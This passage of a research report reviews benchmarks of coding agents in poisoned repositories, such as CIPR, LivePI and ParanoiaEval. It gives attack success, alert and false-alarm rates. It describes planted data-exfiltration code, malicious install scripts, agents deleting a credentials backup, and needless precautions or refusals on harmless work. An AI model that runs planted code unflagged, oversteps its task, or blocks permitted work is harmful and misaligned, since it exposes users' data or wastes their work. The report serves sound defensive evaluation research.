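| Task success rate | Runs in which the agent completed the user's task | Run everything without checking it |
| Safe-useful rate | Runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed | Finish the task but pester the user along the way |
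| False-alarm rate | Harmless cases in which the agent warned, asked or refused | Never warn |

The false-alarm rate needs clean repositories, where any warning about malicious content is a mistake. The other security rates need poisoned ones.

Yang and colleagues use a similar pair of rates for classifier review. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the classifier approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. Both rates are per action, so even a low false-block rate can mean frequent interruptions. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of authorised actions, and its errors are independent, a session with 50 such actions has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong block.

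### Coding In Poisoned Repos

CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos) is the August 2026 benchmark from Zhu and colleagues. In one of its tasks, which is very close to the running example, the agent is told to run a project's tests and "make sure they pass". The other tasks are setting up the project, fixing a reported bug and adding a requested feature.

Zhu and colleagues chose 20 real repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and planted code that would send data to a server they controlled. In half of the runs, the harmful code was in a file that the task would probably lead the agent to use. In the other half, that file only called a script hidden deeper in the repository. The agent worked in an isolated container and could do anything there without asking.

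They also varied the wording of the request and the skills and rules the agent received. There were four wordings: a plain one, a chatty and vague one, a terse and indirect one, and one full of typos. The agent had either no skills or rules, ordinary productivity skills, or those skills plus security rules. With four tasks, this gives 48 combinations. Running each on 20 repositories with both kinds of planted code makes 1,920 runs.

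An attack counted as successful only if the server received the data. GPT-4o read the session logs and judged whether the agent had flagged the planted code. On 192 logs that people also checked, GPT-4o and the human reviewers both found an alert rate of 10.4%. The rates matched because GPT-4o's three false positives cancelled out its three misses.

The main results are for Codex with GPT-5.4. The last column is worked out from the others.

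| Task | Attack success | Alerts | Task success | Safe-useful | Successful runs in which the attack also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 20% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% | 7% |

Bug fixing looks best on attack success, but set-up has the highest safe-useful rate because the agent completed far more of those tasks.

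In all four combinations of harness and model that Zhu and colleagues tried, their figures show lower alert rates for both kinds of issue fixing than for running tests, although they say running tests had the lowest rate in each. Running tests does stand out for combining a high attack success rate with few alerts, which matters more to users. Zhu and colleagues also describe the gap between running tests and fixing bugs as 4.5-fold, although 45.5% is about 5.3 times 8.6%.

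### What the test-running figures mean for a user

The task success and safe-useful rates can be combined with the attack success rate to give all four possible outcomes of a test-running session.

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task | 34.9% | 33.8% |
| Agent didn't complete the task | 19.6% | 11.7% |

In 1,000 such sessions, the agent would get the tests passing in 687. In 338 of those, about half, the planted code would also send out the user's data. The agent would flag the planted code in only 94 of the 1,000 sessions. Even if all 94 warnings came in sessions where the tests passed and the data leaked, the user would see passing tests, lose data and get no warning in the other 244.

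In both the test-running and bug-fixing tasks, the planted code was in a test file. An agent told to run the tests will probably run that file, while an agent fixing a bug may run only the few tests related to the bug. The attack success rate for bug fixes was therefore probably low because the agent was less exposed to the planted code, not because it noticed the code, which it flagged in only 1.3% of runs.

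The comparison with set-up has a different problem, because Zhu and colleagues planted the suspicious code for that task in a build or configuration file. The agent may be more suspicious during set-up, or the code may stand out more in a short configuration file than in a test file. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

One pair of runs used the repository of axios, the library that attackers poisoned in March 2026. In the set-up run, the agent read the package manifest, noticed a suspicious install script and warned the user before running it. In the testing run, it read a poisoned test set-up file, treated it as ordinary test code and kept fixing and rerunning tests without warning the user.

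Reading the planted file didn't reliably protect the user. In runs without skills or rules, the agent read it in 86.4% of set-up tasks and 72.3% of test-running tasks. During set-up, the attack succeeded in 26.4% of the runs where the agent read the file, and the published rates imply about 50% where it didn't. In test-running tasks, the attack succeeded more often when the agent read the file (51.3%) than when it didn't (about 27%). Reading probably didn't cause the extra successful attacks. An agent often opens a test file because a test has just failed, and by then the planted code may already have run. These rates don't distinguish reading the file before the code ran from reading it afterwards.

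### Terse requests

Attacks succeeded in 20.5% of runs with terse, indirect requests and 25.8% of runs with plain ones. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations. They first suggest that an underspecified request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and so come across the poisoned files. Later they examine one pair of runs in which the agent made 52 tool calls after the plain request, but after the terse one made only 37 and never reached the planted code. They conclude that the agent "simply does less".

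The second explanation fits the data better. Terse requests also lowered the alert rate slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%, whereas an agent that had found more poisoned files should have raised more alerts. Task success fell from 62.3% to 54.7%. The safe-useful rate was 40.5%, compared with 42.5% for the plain wording, so terse requests had no overall benefit. Someone who looked only at attack success might have recommended them as a safety measure.

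### What security rules changed

The security rules came on top of ordinary skills, so the fairest comparison is with the runs that had those skills alone.

| Configuration | Attack success | Alerts | Task success | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills or rules | 22.6% | 10.5% | 64.3% | 46.3% |
| Skills only | 25.5% | 10.1% | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| Skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% | 57.2% | 41.2% |

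Compared with skills alone, the rules raised alerts by 4.7 percentage points and lowered attack success by 3.2 points. The rise in alerts is probably real, but the drop in attack success is small enough to be due to chance. Attack success with the rules was almost the same as with no configuration.

The security rules did not measurably reduce task success in this benchmark. Task success was 7.1 points lower with productivity skills and security rules than with neither, but the whole drop appeared when the agent received the skills. Adding the rules raised task success slightly, by 1.4 points. The rules might still have caused needless warnings, which CIPR couldn't measure because all its repositories were poisoned.

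The rules seem to have helped most during set-up. Averaged over the four wordings, alerts during set-up rose from about 31% to 43%, and attack success fell from 26% to 19%. During test runs, alerts rose from 8% to 12% and attack success fell from 49% to 43%. For bug fixes, attack success rose by about two percentage points. Each of these averages covers about 160 runs, so the smaller changes don't mean much.

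### The same model in another harness

Zhu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and tested two other models. These results are for runs without skills or rules.

| Harness and model | Attack success | Alerts | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
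| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode cut attack success by about two-thirds. For running tests, it fell from 44.7% to 13.1%. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5 inside Codex made almost no difference.

The attack success rate was lower in OpenCode, but the agent also raised fewer alerts and completed fewer tasks there, so it may often have stopped before reaching the planted code. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that OpenCode made the model more careful. However, attack success fell by more than task success did, so stopping early may not be the whole explanation.

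Zhu and colleagues call Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 consistently the most resistant combination, but their figures show that it completed none of its 610 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 is a capable model, so this looks more like a fault in the set-up or scoring than a true result. Until someone explains it, the low attack success rate is weak evidence of good judgement, because an agent that fails every task may not run much code.

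The paper also gives conflicting figures for Codex with GPT-5.4. For runs without skills or rules, it reports a task success rate of 64.3% in one place and 36.8% in another, though the attack and alert rates match. The safe-useful rate for the same runs is 46.3%, which can't be higher than the task success rate, so it must go with the 64.3% figure. The estimate that the attack succeeded in half of the completed test-running sessions also depends on the 64.3% figure, but the 45.5% attack success rate for running tests doesn't.

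CIPR's results are limited in other ways. It tests only data theft, so it doesn't cover code that deletes files or installs a back door. The agents had full autonomy, with no trust prompt, permission prompts or classifier review to stop them. The repositories were all popular, with thousands of stars each, so the models may have been more familiar with their code than with a small library's.

### What other benchmarks add

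CIPR doesn't include control runs on the same repositories without the planted code, so it can't measure false alarms or how many tasks the agents would have completed if nobody had tampered with the files. Some other benchmarks include harmless projects, but none covers everything CIPR leaves out.

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether agents check where research software comes from, and included unmodified copies of each project. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured needless precautions on harmless coding tasks. Two benchmarks discussed earlier in this report also include some harmless work.

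| Benchmark | What it adds | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* | The timing of warnings; a few clean projects; four harnesses | A precise false-alarm rate |
| *LivePI* | Attacks through repository links; interruptions to ordinary work | False alarms by the agent itself |
| Shan | Unmodified projects; runs with and without an approval step | Malicious packages; people who refuse |
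| Luo and colleagues | Needless precautions, with and without a reason for them | Attacks |

### Warnings that come too late

CIPR's alert rate doesn't depend on when the agent raises the alert. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* is stricter and counts an attack as caught only if the agent avoids or flags the problem before installing anything. Its tests covered misleading package names, untrusted package sources and versions with known security flaws, across nine combinations of harness and model.

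When a project required package versions with known flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code installed them in all 30 runs and named the flaw afterwards in 28. Counting those warnings would give an alert rate of 93%, but the study scores all 30 runs as failures. A late warning is still useful here because the user can replace the package before anyone exploits the flaw. It helps much less if a package has already run malicious code during installation. In separate tests with misspelled or lookalike package names, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 runs and warned too late in 68 of them.

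The harness mattered here as well, but neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI was always safer. Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted package source on the user's own machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the source was on an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and in all 10 in Copilot CLI. The study attributes the first result to Claude Code's pause before running a command, and the second to security instructions in Copilot CLI's system prompt. A ranking of harnesses based on one attack could therefore be wrong for another.

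### LivePI's repository tests

*LivePI* tests OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and other services. Only four of its 169 cases involve a link to a malicious repository or package. All four attacks succeeded against each of GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6.

Four cases can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Even four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of about 40%. The paper therefore describes the result as a sign of severe risk, not a precise estimate. Across all 169 cases, which mostly involved planted text, attack success ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how it handles a repository.

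The paper also tested a defence that filters suspicious text and checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack. But the researchers had designed its rules for the attacks in the benchmark, so the result doesn't show that they would stop a new attack.

They then measured how often the defence interrupted harmless work. Over 123 ordinary tasks, it sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person for review and blocked one, or 1% in total. At most nine tasks, about 7%, were therefore interrupted. This is a useful measure of friction, but it doesn't show whether the agent still completed those tasks. The rate could also be higher in a software project, where installing packages and running scripts are routine.

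### False alarms on clean repositories

Because nearly all repositories are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most warnings are wrong. Suppose a share $p$ of repositories is malicious, and an agent flags a share $r$ of the malicious ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The share of its warnings that are correct is:

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If about one repository in 18,000 is malicious, the rough ratio used earlier, then an agent that catches every malicious repository and has a 1% false-alarm rate is correct in only about one warning in 180. If malicious repositories are a hundred times more common, about 36% of its warnings are correct.

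A false-alarm rate of 1% would be good compared with some automatic scanners. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files. Its own scanner wrongly flagged 1.13% of them, while two others flagged 17.4% and 50.4%. These results are for scanners, not coding agents, which can look at the rest of the project before deciding. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that repeated false denials may lead users to turn off a safeguard or grant broader permissions.

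No agent raised a false alarm on the clean projects in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. This is encouraging, but the paper describes the number of projects as small and the check as narrow. Thirty independent runs without a false alarm would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and it would take about 300 to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

The paper also tested a program that checks packages before Claude Code installs them. On the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, its name and source checks raised five false alarms. The name of each flagged package differed by one character from that of another real package. The program checks only a package's name, source and version, so this result doesn't show how often an agent would misjudge ordinary code.

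Shan ran 384 trials on unmodified copies of six research projects, and agents declined to install the software in 53, or about 14%. These refusals shouldn't all be counted as false alarms, because the containers had no network connection. Many installations couldn't have worked, and an agent may have declined for that reason. Most refusals seem to have come from a small model running on a personal computer. Over the whole study, Claude Sonnet 5 declined in only 4 of 360 trials.

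Shan's main result is that agents were not cautious enough. Some of the modified copies came with signatures or other records of where the software came from. An agent opened one of these records before installing in only 9 of the 1,920 trials, and no agent ran a command to verify one. Agents can therefore be needlessly reluctant in some sessions and still skip useful checks in nearly all of them.

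### Needless precautions

A coding agent can waste a user's time without raising a false alarm about malware. It might back up a file that the project can regenerate, or ask the user to confirm a decision they have already explained. Luo and colleagues studied this behaviour with 200 pairs of tasks from 50 repositories. The tasks in each pair differed in one fact. In one version, that fact made a precaution unnecessary, for example by showing that the project could recreate the data. In the other, the researchers removed or reversed the fact.

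This design can separate good judgement from a general lack of caution. Luo and colleagues call their measure of judgement evidence responsiveness:

$$ER = 1 - \frac{V^+}{V^-}$$

Here $V^+$ is how often the agent took the precaution when the evidence made it unnecessary, and $V^-$ is how often it took it without that evidence. An agent that ignores the evidence scores zero, and one that never takes the precaution when it is unnecessary scores one.

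Eight models worked on the tasks in Claude Code or Codex, for a total of 9,600 runs. The table includes six of them.

| Model | Precaution taken when unnecessary | Precaution taken without that evidence | Evidence responsiveness | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 78.7% | 25% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 45.5% | 51% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 30.0% | 63% | 90.3% |
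| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.7% | 51.3% | 66% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0% | 52.5% | 60% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 45.2% | 43% | 92.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 took the fewest unnecessary precautions, but mainly because it took few precautions in any situation. Haiku 4.5 took more unnecessary precautions but adjusted slightly better to the evidence. Measuring only the false-alarm rate would favour Sonnet 4.6, just as measuring only the attack success rate favours an agent that does nothing.

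Task success hardly reflected the problem, since the agent still completed the task in 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution. But when Luo and colleagues asked 20 developers to rate 800 completed runs without telling them which model had done the work, the runs with unnecessary precautions averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale and the others 3.85. The developers would have accepted the work without changes in 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions and 78% of the others.

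These figures mostly cover precautions against ordinary problems, such as bugs and lost data, so they aren't false-alarm rates for unfamiliar repositories. The precautions included extra tests as well as questions to the user, and a model that repeats tests too often won't necessarily treat a harmless install script as suspicious. Luo and colleagues also removed instruction files for coding agents from the repositories.

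Two combinations of model and harness appear in both this benchmark and CIPR. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.5 in Codex (6.6% vs. 23.0%) and took fewer unnecessary precautions (11.2% vs. 25.5%). This might suggest that an agent can resist attacks without being overcautious, but it is only one comparison, and CIPR recorded no completed tasks for Sonnet 4.6 in those runs.

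### Permission modes and the wording of the task

Few of these tests show what happens when an agent has to ask for approval. Shan compared a harness that asked for approval before every command with one that didn't. Agents opened a record of the software's origin before installing in 3 of 960 trials with approval and 6 of 960 without it, so the approval requirement didn't make them check more. But a script granted all 4,498 requests, whereas a person might have refused some or asked the agent where the software came from.

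Qu's comparison, which favoured the harness that asks before continuing, involved ordinary requests and no attacker. In one test, the user casually asked each agent to clean up a folder containing two junk files and a backup of some credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research, reports that removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do from the request raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. A benchmark whose requests state their limits could therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be with a user who types "get the tests passing".
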